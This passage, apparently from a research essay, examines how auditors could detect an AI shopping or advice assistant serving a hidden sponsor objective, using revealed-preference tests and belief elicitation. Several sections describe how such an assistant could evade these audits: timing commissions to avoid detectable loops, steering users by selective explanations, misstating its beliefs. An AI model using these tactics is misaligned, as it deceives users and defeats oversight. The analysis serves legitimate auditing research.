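The recommendations can become inconsistent if the commission varies. In the laptop example, suppose the commission on B is $80 when the menu is {A, B} and $20 when it is {A, B, C}. B's total falls from $930 to $870, so the assistant recommends B from the first menu and A from the second, which violates WARP.

The same can happen with budgets. Suppose the assistant puts 75% of the budget into x when the sponsor pays a commission, and the user's preferred 50% otherwise.

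| Commission | Prices | Budget | Bundle bought | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (1, 1) | 100 | (50, 50) | 95 |
| On | (2, 1) | 152 | (57, 38) | 150 |

Each time, the assistant could have bought the other bundle and had money left over, so the two purchases violate GARP. A violation requires the cost of the other bundle divided by the budget to be at most 1 for both purchases and below 1 for at least one, so the product of the two ratios must be below 1. That product is ½ + t/8 + 3/(8t), where t is the price of x relative to y with the commission on, divided by the same relative price with it off. A violation is therefore possible only when t is between 1 and 3.

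A sponsor could therefore avoid violations by paying the commission only when x is on sale. Then t would be below 1, and no budgets could produce a loop. The auditor would see an assistant that buys more x when x is cheap, as an ordinary shopper would.

Even when a violation occurs, it can be small compared with the user's loss. To calculate the CCEI, the auditor multiplies every budget by the same fraction before working out what the chooser could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest fraction that leaves no loops. For the purchases in the table it is 150/152, or about 0.987, which economists often describe as a waste of 1.3% of income. The user loses 13.4% on the purchase made with the commission on.

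In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects to describing the index (CCEI) as a measure of wasted money. Wasting money means failing to get the most out of it by some standard of welfare, and that standard can't be the chooser's own utility, because no utility function explains choices that violate GARP. He instead says that a CCEI of 0.8 means there is some utility function for which the chooser could never have done better while spending 20% less. An auditor of an AI assistant has an advantage over the economist because the user's utility can serve as the standard.

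Echenique also shows that the CCEI can be insensitive to how often preferences change. He describes a consumer with two selves. One spends 10% of the budget on the first of two goods, and the other spends 90%. Prices alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and the budget is always 1. The CCEI is 0.8 whether the two selves take turns or the second appears only once in ten periods. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that served a sponsor in one of every ten purchases could score the same as one that did so in half of them.

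### Dividing the loss into two parts

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, use the same scale to measure how inconsistent choices are and how far they are from a given utility function. For each purchase, they find the least money that would have reached the same utility at the same prices and divide it by what the chooser spent. This ratio is the 0.866 in the example above. Subtracting it from 1 gives the loss on that purchase. They combine the losses by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

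They prove that if one calculates this total for every well-behaved utility function, the lowest value it can approach is a standard measure of inconsistency, which Varian proposed in 1990. That measure is the smallest adjustment to the budgets that removes all the loops, and it allows a different adjustment for each purchase. The loss under any particular utility function therefore has two parts:

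total loss = inconsistency + distance from that utility function.

Halevy and colleagues developed a method to find out how well economists' formulas describe people's choices. It splits the misfit into two parts. The first comes from inconsistency in the choices and depends only on them. The second is the additional misfit from insisting on one utility function, or one family of them, when another would have fitted better. An auditor can use the method by replacing the economist's formula with the user's stated utility.

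| Chooser | Total loss | Inconsistency | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that always puts 75% into x | 13.40% | 0% | 13.40% |
| Assistant with the commission off, then on | 9.47% | 0.93% | 8.54% |
| Human subject 320 | 13.22% | 0% | 13.22% |
| Human subject 209 | 5.63% | 2.88% | 2.75% |

The first two rows apply the method to the examples above. Even when the commission varies and the purchases violate GARP, about nine tenths of the loss is distance from the user's utility, which a coherence test doesn't measure.

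The two human subjects had each made 50 choices in an earlier experiment on risky investments. Halevy and colleagues compared the subjects' choices with a formula that has two adjustable parameters for attitudes to risk. Subject 320 was perfectly consistent, yet even the best-fitting version of the formula described her choices poorly. Subject 209 violated GARP 114 times, but the formula described that subject's choices much better than Subject 320's.

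A simpler version of the method works for menus, where there is no money to measure. The auditor counts the recommendations that depart from the user's ranking. The inconsistency part of that count is the smallest number of recommendations the auditor would have to discard to make the rest consistent with one another. In the earlier laptop example, the user ranks the laptops A, B, C, and one assistant recommends only by commission, in the order C, B, A. All four of its recommendations depart from her ranking, but the inconsistency part is zero. Another assistant recommends A from {A, B} and {A, C} but B from {B, C} and {A, B, C}. It departs from her ranking once, and that departure counts entirely as inconsistency. The first assistant passes the coherence test and the second fails it, although the second serves her much better.

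### When the user has stated only a few comparisons

An auditor can test recommendations against the user's preferences without a utility function or a full ranking, by combining the few preferences the user stated with those revealed by the assistant's recommendations.

Suppose the user has said only that she prefers A to B. The assistant recommends B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. These recommendations fit the ranking B, C, A, so they pass the coherence test. Neither contradicts her directly, because the assistant never had to choose between A and B. But the recommendations put B above C and C above A, which together put B above A. She prefers A to B, so no ranking that matches her preference can explain both recommendations.

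To run the test, the auditor lists every stated comparison and every comparison that a recommendation implies. A recommendation places the recommended option above everything else on its menu. If the list contains a loop, the assistant fails. If there is no loop, a suitable ranking exists. The auditor can build one by placing first an option that has nothing above it, setting that option aside, and repeating with the rest.

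Nishimura, Ok and Quah proved a general version of this result in 2017. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, it applies to any kind of option and to any partial ordering, including one that covers infinitely many pairs, so the ordering can come from a rule. In their example, a consumer buys claims that pay out in one of two equally likely events. A claim on the first event costs 2 and a claim on the second costs 1. The consumer has 2 to spend and buys one claim on the first event. A single purchase can't violate GARP. But the consumer could have bought two claims on the second event, for the same chance of receiving 2 instead of 1. The purchase therefore fails the test against the rule that consumers prefer more money at the same odds.

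Rules of this kind are useful to an auditor because people can state them easily and with confidence. A user who says "if two laptops are otherwise identical, I want the cheaper one" has ranked many pairs in one sentence. A rule may also concern the information an assistant uses. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent that recommends higher prices, on average, when its information suggests that the user is wealthy. The clearest case is an agent that does this after the user has explicitly asked it not to. An auditor could test for this behavior by comparing recommendations to users who differ only in apparent wealth, without knowing how any of them ranks the products.

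The choice of statements matters as much as their number. If the auditor has recommendations from every menu, a consistent assistant fails only if it reverses at least one of the user's stated comparisons. A statement about two products that the user and the sponsor would rank the same way can't expose a hidden objective. The most useful statements are those in which the user prefers a product that earns the sponsor nothing to one that earns it a profit.

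### Consistent models that miss the user's preferences

*Learning to Be Homo Economicus* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with GPT-4, found that a language model can give highly consistent recommendations that only partly reflect its user's preferences. The model recommended how a customer should divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. Each set had 25 decisions with different returns. With no information about the customer, GPT-4's average consistency score (CCEI) was 1.000. When it was first given 25 of a person's own choices, the average was 0.970, still well above that of human subjects.

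The researchers then created 100 simulated customers with known utility functions that varied in risk aversion and disappointment aversion (giving extra weight to the worse outcome). The researchers showed GPT-4 between 1 and 175 of each customer's choices and estimated the same two parameters from its recommendations. After one choice, the risk aversion estimated from the recommendations was unrelated to the customer's, but the two became more closely related as GPT-4 saw more choices. For disappointment aversion, the relationship stayed close to zero even after 175 choices.

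Without customer data, GPT-4 gave slightly more weight to the better outcome, whereas human subjects on average gave more weight to the worse one. No sponsor was involved, and a consistency test would not have revealed the difference. The model is now several generations old, so these results are mainly useful as an illustration of the method. Kim and colleagues could measure how well GPT-4 followed its customers' preferences only because they had written the customers' utility functions themselves.

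Yamin and colleagues used a similar approach with newer models, including GPT-5, and stated how much worse the user considered one kind of error than another. For example, a user might say that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving aside the option to defer, a model that followed this instruction would diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeded 1/11, or about 9%. A model that treated the two errors as equally bad would do so only above 50%. Both rules are consistent, and they give different answers only for patients whose probability of illness falls between the two thresholds.

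The researchers compared each model's implied costs before and after telling it to adopt particular values. They could then see whether the costs reached the requested values, fell short, went too far or moved in the wrong direction. They could detect the models' difficulty in adopting the requested costs only because they had a target for comparison.

### Written instructions and past choices

The weakness of the second view is that the auditor has to know what the user wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* reports an experiment in which Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared written instructions with past choices as ways of finding this out.

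The 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, made 13 choices between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for AI agents, with those choices available on the screen, and made 13 new choices. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from different information. Subjects had a reason to write good instructions because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

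| Information the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

The subjects' own instructions improved an agent's prediction accuracy by only six percentage points. Two past choices were enough to match that, if they came from the harder questions. The main problem seems to have been writing the instructions, since the ones Claude wrote worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the subjects'.

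Past choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of subjects and less accurate ones for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects were poor judges of which would work better for them. When the two differed in accuracy, only 56% of subjects chose to rely on the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Instructions worked less well for people with more complicated attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, and the standard theory of choice under risk does not allow that to reverse a preference. These choices are still compatible with a single ranking of the four lotteries, so they would pass a coherence test. The experiment gave subjects four opportunities to show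 reversals of this general kind. Each additional reversal reduced the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and the accuracy of predictions from past choices by 2.6.

An auditor also has to decide which evidence of the user's preferences to trust. Predictions based on a subject's instructions conflicted with those based on the subject's past choices in 25% of cases with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. When the agents received both kinds of information, Claude's predictions matched the instruction-based ones in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4's did in 49%. Two assistants with no hidden objective could therefore make different recommendations to the same user from the same information.

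Another drawback of relying on past choices is that people make mistakes. Some of the human subjects in Kim and colleagues' data had picked investments that were worse than an available alternative by the rule about money and odds described above. After seeing one such subject's choices, GPT-4 recommended the same kind of mistake. A test against past choices would have counted this in GPT-4's favor and penalized an assistant that recommended the better investment.

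### Preferences with gaps

Some critics object that a full set of preferences may not exist for the auditor to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's values are sometimes too different to compare. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap. A slight improvement to one option would settle a tie but may not close a gap. The paper also cites experiments which found that some people have incomplete preferences.

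Gaps in a user's preferences can make acceptable recommendations fail the loop test. Suppose the user who prefers A to B can't compare C with either of them. If the assistant recommends B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}, both recommendations are acceptable to her, because neither menu contains an option she prefers to the one recommended. Together, however, they fail the test, because the test requires a complete ranking that agrees with her statements and she doesn't have one.

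This failure may still matter if one recommendation builds on another. Suppose she owns laptop A, and the assistant persuades her to exchange it for C and later C for B. Each exchange was acceptable to her when she made it, but she ends up with a laptop she likes less than A. A sponsor could profit from leading her through such a sequence. If the two recommendations were unrelated, an auditor should ask her about C before treating the loop as a departure from her wishes.

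A simpler check avoids the problem by looking only for recommendations made when the menu contained something the user had said she preferred. Any such recommendation goes against her wishes, even if her other preferences are incomplete. But this check would miss an assistant that steered her only between options she had not compared directly. If her preferences really don't rank those options, it isn't clear that such steering harms her, since by her own account neither is better.

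### Preferences that form during the conversation

Users may also develop their preferences while they talk to the assistant. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which determines what terrain the boots are safe on. She can't state a preference about it until someone explains it.

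In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about 10 features, such as the neckline and material. They could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. None could answer every question without help. When people asked for examples, these led to a stated preference 85% of the time. Explanations did so 75% of the time.

Users' answers can also depend on how and when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also view a medical treatment more favorably when they read about survival rates than about the equivalent death rates. On this view, asking people for a preference helps to create it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) adds that people can answer the same question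 differently within a short period, even about attitudes researchers expect to be stable.

A sponsored assistant could pass the user-preference test by influencing the preferences that the auditor uses as the standard. Suppose the sponsor's boots have deep lugs but are too narrow for most people. The assistant could explain lug depth at length and never mention width. The user would then say that she wants deep lugs, and the sponsor's boots would best match her stated preferences. To detect this, an auditor would need to estimate what she would have wanted after a fuller explanation, for instance by having a second, independent assistant advise similar users.

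### Secure comparisons and invented users

One answer to these objections is to test the assistant only on comparisons the user is sure of. An auditor could ask the user each question twice, in different words and on different days, and keep only the answers that agree. Simple preferences, such as choosing the cheaper of two identical products, should usually pass this check. A failed test would then be hard to blame on the user's uncertainty, but a pass would be weaker evidence against a hidden objective, because the assistant could still steer the user on the comparisons left out.

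Another answer is to invent the user, as Suleymanov's laboratory setting allows. The auditor gives the assistant a complete set of preferences, or has another model act as the user, so the auditor knows what this user wants. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a person talking to a robot assistant and answers from a fixed profile. Claude is told not to invent preferences outside the profile, and to reply that it doesn't mind if the assistant asks about anything else.

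Test results depend heavily on how much the simulated user reveals at the start. Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers each have one target product in mind. In the clothing version, shoppers begin with preferences on an average of about 4 of the 37 features relevant to their target, and form others only if the assistant gives suitable examples or explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the outset, it found the target 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the shopper form them over five turns, the two settled on the target only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56%.

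An auditor looking for a hidden objective should begin with users who state all their preferences. An assistant makes fewer honest mistakes with these users, so its steering is harder to confuse with error. The auditor's findings may not apply to ordinary users, who know less about what they want and are probably easier to steer.

Another advantage of invented users is that the auditor can vary their preferences and see how the recommendations change. In the budget example, the original user wanted to spend half her money on x. The table adds two users of the same type, one who wants to spend a quarter of her money on x and one who wants to spend three quarters.

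| Share the user wants to spend on x | Loyal assistant | Assistant that always spends 75% on x | Assistant that adds a bonus of ln x to the user's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

With only the original user, the auditor could see that the last two assistants were disloyal but could not tell them apart. Adding the other two users shows that one assistant ignores its users, while the other responds to them but always leans toward x. The assistant that ignores its users would pass a test against the preferences of a user who wanted to spend 75% on x.

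## The view that a failed test does not identify an objective

An assistant that fails a coherence test or a user-preference test has departed from the auditor's standard. The failure does not by itself show that a sponsor is responsible, because a recommendation depends on more than the assistant's objective. To recommend a laptop, an assistant has to identify the available laptops, judge how well each would serve the user, and choose one based on those judgments. Errors at any of these steps can produce the same recommendations as a hidden objective. Repeating the test reduces the effect of random errors but not systematic ones.

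### Misread menus

Kops and Tsakas model an assistant that has one stable ranking but may misread the menu. An interpretation operator, I, maps each menu S to I(S), the set of options the assistant takes the menu to contain. This set can omit options that are on the menu and include options that are not. The assistant recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest.

The only restriction is monotonicity, which means that if every option on menu S is also on menu T, then everything in I(S) is also in I(T). For example, an assistant may be wrong about which papers count as economics and which count as social science, but it must still treat every economics paper as a social science paper.

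Monotonicity lets an auditor infer how the assistant ranks options from two menus where one contains the other. Suppose the assistant recommends A from the smaller menu and B from the larger one. It must have noticed A on the smaller menu, so it also noticed A on the larger one. Since it recommended B anyway, it ranks B above A. Kops and Tsakas's No Shifted Cycles condition forbids such comparisons from forming a loop. In the shortest case, if one pair of menus shows that B ranks above A, no other pair may show the reverse. They prove that this condition holds if and only if some ranking and some monotone interpretation explain the recommendations.

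One of the assistants in the earlier laptop examples recommends A from {A, B} and {A, C}, but B from {B, C} and {A, B, C}. These choices violate WARP, but the following misreadings would explain them if the assistant ranked B above A.

| Menu | What the assistant takes it to contain | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B} or {A, C} | A | A |
| {B, C} or {A, B, C} | A and B | B |

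The misreading explains the inconsistency but doesn't rule out a hidden objective. This assistant ranks B above A, contrary to the user's preference, and recommends A from {A, B} only because it overlooks B.

The assistant whose commission changed between menus did the reverse, recommending B from {A, B} and A from all three. By the same reasoning, it ranks A above B, as the user does, and it could have recommended B from the shorter menu because it overlooked A. The real cause in that example was a commission, but an auditor who saw only the recommendations could not rule out an assistant that shares the user's ranking and sometimes overlooks options.

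Even when misreading is the right explanation, the recommendations reveal only part of the assistant's ranking. The assistant in the table never recommends C and may never have noticed it, so its ranking could place C first, last or in the middle. Kops and Tsakas prove that an auditor can infer only the comparisons from nested menus and those that follow from them by transitivity. So an assistant may not share the user's preferences even if all its recommendations suit her. For example, it might rank a sponsor's laptop first but not have noticed it on any menu so far.

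A stronger condition, double monotonicity, lets the auditor recover the whole ranking. It adds the converse of monotonicity, so that whenever I(S) is contained in I(T), S must be contained in T. Kops and Tsakas show that the only misreadings this allows are relabelings, in which the assistant reads each option as exactly one option and no two options as the same one. A catalog with shuffled product codes would have this effect. If the assistant reads A as B, B as C and C as A, and ranks them A, B, C, it recommends B when only A is in stock, and A from {B, C}. The auditor can undo the relabeling by offering each laptop alone and noting what the assistant recommends. However, double monotonicity rules out most ordinary misreadings, including overlooking an option.

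### How much misreading can excuse

Monotone misreading cannot explain a WARP violation by an assistant that always recommends an option on the menu, even when there is only one. If the assistant recommends laptop A when A is the only option, its reading of that menu includes A, and so does its reading of every larger menu containing A. The same holds for the other laptops, so the assistant never overlooks one that is on offer. Its reading may include laptops that are not on offer, but it never recommends them, so its recommendation must be the best of those on offer. Its choices therefore follow a single ranking and satisfy WARP.

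Both misreadings described above therefore require the assistant to recommend the wrong laptop when only one is in stock. An auditor can check this with a single question, and most assistants would presumably pass. The misreading argument is stronger when the menu is a description, such as "economics papers" or "laptops for students," because the assistant then has to decide what belongs on it.

A sceptic could reply that monotonicity is unrealistic. An assistant may notice a laptop on a short list and miss it on a long one, which monotonicity forbids. But without monotonicity, misreading can explain any recommendations from the menu, because we can assume that the assistant notices only the laptop it recommends. Kops and Tsakas prove that the recommendations then reveal nothing about the ranking. Misreading would be impossible to rule out as an explanation, whether the assistant is honest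 or takes commissions.

Knowing the user's preferences helps less than usual if misreading is possible. When she prefers A to B, a single recommendation of B from {A, B} doesn't show that the assistant ranks B above A, because it may have missed A. The auditor can then offer A alone. If the assistant recommends it, monotonicity implies that the assistant also noticed A on the longer menu and ranked B higher. The loop test still works if the auditor uses only the comparisons from nested menus and adds the user's stated preferences. A loop means that no ranking that agrees with her could have produced the recommendations, even with monotone misreading.

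### Beliefs that look like bias

An assistant can read the menu correctly and share the user's goals, yet still recommend the wrong product because of what it believes. Suppose the user values laptop A at 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and laptop B, which is certain to work, at 70. The assistant has to judge how likely A is to work.

| Assistant | Chance that A works, in its judgment | Score for A | Score for B | Recommendation |
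|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 65% | 65 | 70 | B |
| Honest | 80% | 80 | 70 | A |
| Adds a hidden 15 for B | 80% | 80 | 85 | B |

The first and third assistants make the same recommendation for different reasons. Even an auditor who knows exactly how much the user values each outcome can't tell these two assistants apart, so the user-preference test has the same problem as the coherence test.

More recommendations help only if the auditor varies something that affects the two assistants differently. If only the value of B changes, both assistants switch from A to B when B is worth 65. But if the value of a working A doubles to 200, the honest assistant switches when B is worth 130, and the other when B is worth 145. Two such switching points, one for each value of a working A, are enough to distinguish an assistant's belief from a fixed bonus if both stay the same between questions.

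This method fails if the hidden objective marks down A's value by a fixed percentage. For example, an assistant might believe A has an 80% chance of working but secretly mark down A's value by 18.75%. If A is worth 100 when it works, the assistant gives it a score of 65. An honest assistant that believes the chance is 65% gives A the same score at every value the auditor tries, so the two make the same recommendations.

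An auditor who knows how products actually perform can infer more. For example, the assistant may have recommended B in a group of similar cases when A would have worked in 80% of them. Recommending A instead would have raised the average value to the user from 70 to 80. An assistant that served the user and used its information accurately would not have missed that improvement, so either this assistant's beliefs were wrong or it had another goal.

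Perhaps the assistant could have been accurate but didn't look into the matter carefully enough. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate a 2015 theorem by the economists Caplin and Dean that can be used to test this explanation when the user's utility is known. The test is whether a single assumption about the effort of gathering information could make the chooser's attention sensible in every task. Suppose a correct recommendation is worth 1,000 to the user in one task and 100 in another, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The assistant is right 60% of the time in the first task and 90% in the second, for a total expected value of 690. If it swapped its levels of care, the total would be 960 for the same effort. Effort can't explain these results if it depends only on the information gathered and utility counts equally in both tasks. In practice, the higher-value task may also be harder,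 so the auditor would need tasks of similar difficulty.

These tests can rule out an honest assistant with accurate beliefs and some kinds of honest inattention, but not an honest assistant with mistaken beliefs. A sponsor could even create those mistaken beliefs, for instance by filling the assistant's training data with bad reviews of A. The assistant would then sincerely give A a 65% chance and try to serve the user, while the sponsor got the recommendation it wanted.

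### Asking the model what it believes

Yamin and colleagues respond to the belief problem by measuring beliefs separately from decisions. In the medical experiment described earlier, they asked for the probability of illness in one conversation and the decision in another, so a model could not adjust its stated probability to fit a decision it had just made.

Their calculation assigns a cost to each unwelcome outcome: c(FP) for a false alarm, c(FN) for a missed illness and c(D) for deferring. If the stated probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

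diagnose: (1 − p) · c(FP)

rule out: p · c(FN)

defer: c(D).

A fully consistent model would always choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. To allow for departures from this, the researchers assume that the probability of each decision is proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost, as in the multinomial logit model. They then find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely, though only the ratios between these costs are meaningful.

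A hidden objective could show up in these ratios. Suppose the model assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a missed illness and 0.5 to a deferral. It should then rule out the illness when its probability is below 5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If the clinic secretly rewarded further testing, the loss from deferring might fall to 0.2, and the model would defer between 2% and 80%. A patient with a 65% chance of illness would then get more tests instead of a diagnosis. Without the stated probability, an auditor could attribute the extra tests to doubt about the diagnosis.

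The experiment had no sponsor and covered four medical tasks: detecting structural heart disease from hospital records, detecting diabetes from a US health survey, and diagnosing fever and colic in children using probability models specified by clinicians. The researchers tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, none of which is among today's strongest models. They counted how often a model's decision was the best one given the probability the model stated and a set of costs.

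| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for each patient | Costs estimated from its decisions | Estimated costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

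The estimated costs describe the decisions better than the models' own reports do, especially for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. With three possible decisions, random guessing would match a third of the time, and that model's reports matched less often. On the diabetes task, the reports matched none of its decisions, while the estimated costs matched 98.6%.

Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the researchers fitted the estimated costs to the decisions, so those costs were bound to match them fairly well. A high match can also be easy to achieve. In some conditions models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero explains that even if their decisions were not coherent in any other way. The prompts also asked what the costs *should* be, so a model could have described good medical practice rather than its own behavior. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and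 colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between models' stated preferences and their choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. When models could abstain, they were often neutral, and the correlation fell to near zero or below. An auditor shouldn't treat a gap between what a model reports and what it does as evidence of concealment.

### Telling a model which costs to use

When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the costs estimated from the new decisions usually moved in the requested direction, but by the wrong amount. GPT-5 at its high setting was the most likely to come close to the target, defined as moving 80% to 120% of the way from its original costs to the requested ones. GPT-5 at its minimal setting was the most likely to move too little, and Llama was the most likely to move too far. DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Across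 the models, moves in the wrong direction were more common for the balance between missed illnesses and false alarms than for the cost of deferring.

After these instructions, the models' decisions were still moderately coherent, fitting some set of estimated costs 74% to 77% of the time. But those costs often differed from the ones the models had been given. An auditor who saw this in a sponsored assistant might suspect the sponsor, but here the cause was the models' failure to follow instructions.

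The researchers also checked whether the estimates could predict an instruction's effect. They calculated how much each model's errors would cost if it adopted the requested costs exactly and kept its beliefs. The predicted improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, which rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model actually adopted. This is good evidence that the division into beliefs and costs describes something useful about the models' behavior, although the second calculation used the decisions whose effects it was predicting.

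The division worked less well when the researchers changed the beliefs instead. They put the correct probability of illness into the prompt and predicted the improvement, assuming that the model's costs stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when they let the costs change too, because models given an explicit probability acted as if deferring had a higher cost. An auditor who supplies the facts to rule out an honest mistake may therefore change the trade-offs that the test was meant to measure.

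### Whether stated beliefs can be trusted

A model's stated probability is useful to an auditor only if the model acts on it. Some evidence suggests that models often do, at least roughly. In an experiment reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to take on contracts for tasks they might fail, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concludes that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do.

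*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), however, found that models' decisions about patients drew on information missing from their stated probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a group of patients a 40% chance of illness. If that number reflected all the model's information about them, the ill patients would be no more likely to get a diagnosis than the healthy ones. If the ill patients do get more diagnoses, the model's decisions must draw on other information. The paper's tests can refute the claim that the stated probability is the one behind the decisions, but they can't confirm it. A model that passes them behaves like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief, and no test of behavior can establish more than that.

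Yamin and colleagues tested how errors in the stated probabilities would affect their estimated cost ratios. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratios by less than 2%. But the sceptic worries about errors that always favor the same side, and averaging doesn't remove those.

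One of their checks found a possible source of such errors. The probability that a patient is ill does not depend on how costly a mistake would be, so mentioning the costs should not change a model's estimate. Llama's answers to the plain question typically differed from one another by 10 percentage points, but mentioning the costs shifted them by 22. The shifts were smaller for the other models, and for GPT-5 they barely exceeded the ordinary variation between answers. A commission might shift a model's stated probabilities too.

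A sponsored assistant could also misreport its beliefs. In the laptop example, an assistant that gives A an 80% chance could state 65%, which would make its recommendation of B look honest. The auditor can check the stated figure against how often such laptops work. Figures that are too low only for products competing with the sponsor's would be suspicious, but the auditor would have to know which product the sponsor was selling.

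### More rankings than objectives

The third argument for scepticism applies when the auditor explains inconsistent recommendations by a second objective. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves that N − 1 rankings can explain any set of choices among N options, if the auditor may decide which ranking applies to each menu.

The proof starts with a laptop, b, that the assistant does not recommend from the full menu. For every other laptop, it uses a ranking with that laptop first and b second. If the assistant recommends a laptop other than b, the ranking that puts it first explains the recommendation. If the assistant recommends b, the menu is not the full one, so it is missing some laptop x, and the ranking with x first and b second makes b the best of those available. For three laptops, this gives the two rankings that always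 suffice.

Kalai and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. They show that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of all possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks toward zero. So if two rankings explained an assistant's recommendations among 20 laptops, that would be a striking regularity and would lend some support to the view that a second objective leaves a pattern. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* reaches a similar conclusion for choosers who combine several utilities on each menu. Under certain conditions, at most five utilities are typically needed for each "mistake," so the choices of someone who makes few mistakes have a fairly simple explanation.

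But the number of rankings does not reliably indicate the number of objectives. Kalai and colleagues describe two procedures that sound almost the same, and each can be turned into a rule for a sponsored assistant. Suppose the user values A, B and C at 90, 60 and 50, and the commissions on them are $0, $30 and $60.

| Rule | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, B, C} | Rankings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
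| Recommend the user's favorite, unless it pays less than $20; then recommend the highest commission | B | C | B | C | 2 |
| Recommend the user's favorite, unless she values it below 80; then recommend the highest commission | A | A | C | A | 1 |

Both assistants pursue the same two goals. The first violates WARP by recommending B from {B, C} and C from {A, B, C}. The second follows the ranking A, C, B and so satisfies WARP. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that a rule with a minimum for the first goal's value always produces a single ranking, while a rule with a minimum for the second goal's value typically does not.

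The count can also overstate the number of objectives. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable. An assistant that always recommends the second-best option in a fixed order likewise has no second objective, yet explaining its choices among 16 products takes four rankings. Kalai and colleagues also study a chooser who always takes the middle option. They suggest that such a person may be balancing two opposed considerations, as an assistant might if its user wanted low prices and its sponsor wanted high ones. Explaining these choices among 100 products would take more than 40 rankings, and an auditor who counted them would miss the two underlying goals.

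If the auditor knows the user's preferences, this kind of explanation is easier to refute, because one of the rankings must be hers. The auditor sets aside every recommendation that her ranking explains and checks whether a single second ranking explains the rest. For the first rule in the table, her ranking explains only the recommendation of B from {B, C}. The other three recommendations fit the ranking C, B, A, which is the order of the commissions.

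With three laptops, even this version is a weak test. There are 24 possible sets of recommendations from the four menus, and 20 fit the user's ranking plus some other ranking. If the auditor also knows the commissions and requires the second ranking to follow them, 16 still fit. The evidence becomes convincing only with more options, or with a rule for when each ranking applies, such as the fixed probability in Suleymanov's model.

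### Goals and errors of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the most general case against reading objectives from behavior. Their argument is about AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but it applies equally well to humans watching an AI. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behavior the two produce together.

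Three explanations fit the assistant that always recommends the laptop with the highest commission, in the order C, B, A. It could be pursuing commission competently. It could be trying to satisfy the user, who ranks the laptops A, B, C, but reasoning so badly that it always picks the worst option for her. Or it might have no goal and produce these recommendations by habit. All three explanations predict the same recommendation from every menu. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because some planner always maps that reward function to that behavior. Observing the assistant in more situations therefore doesn't identify its goal.

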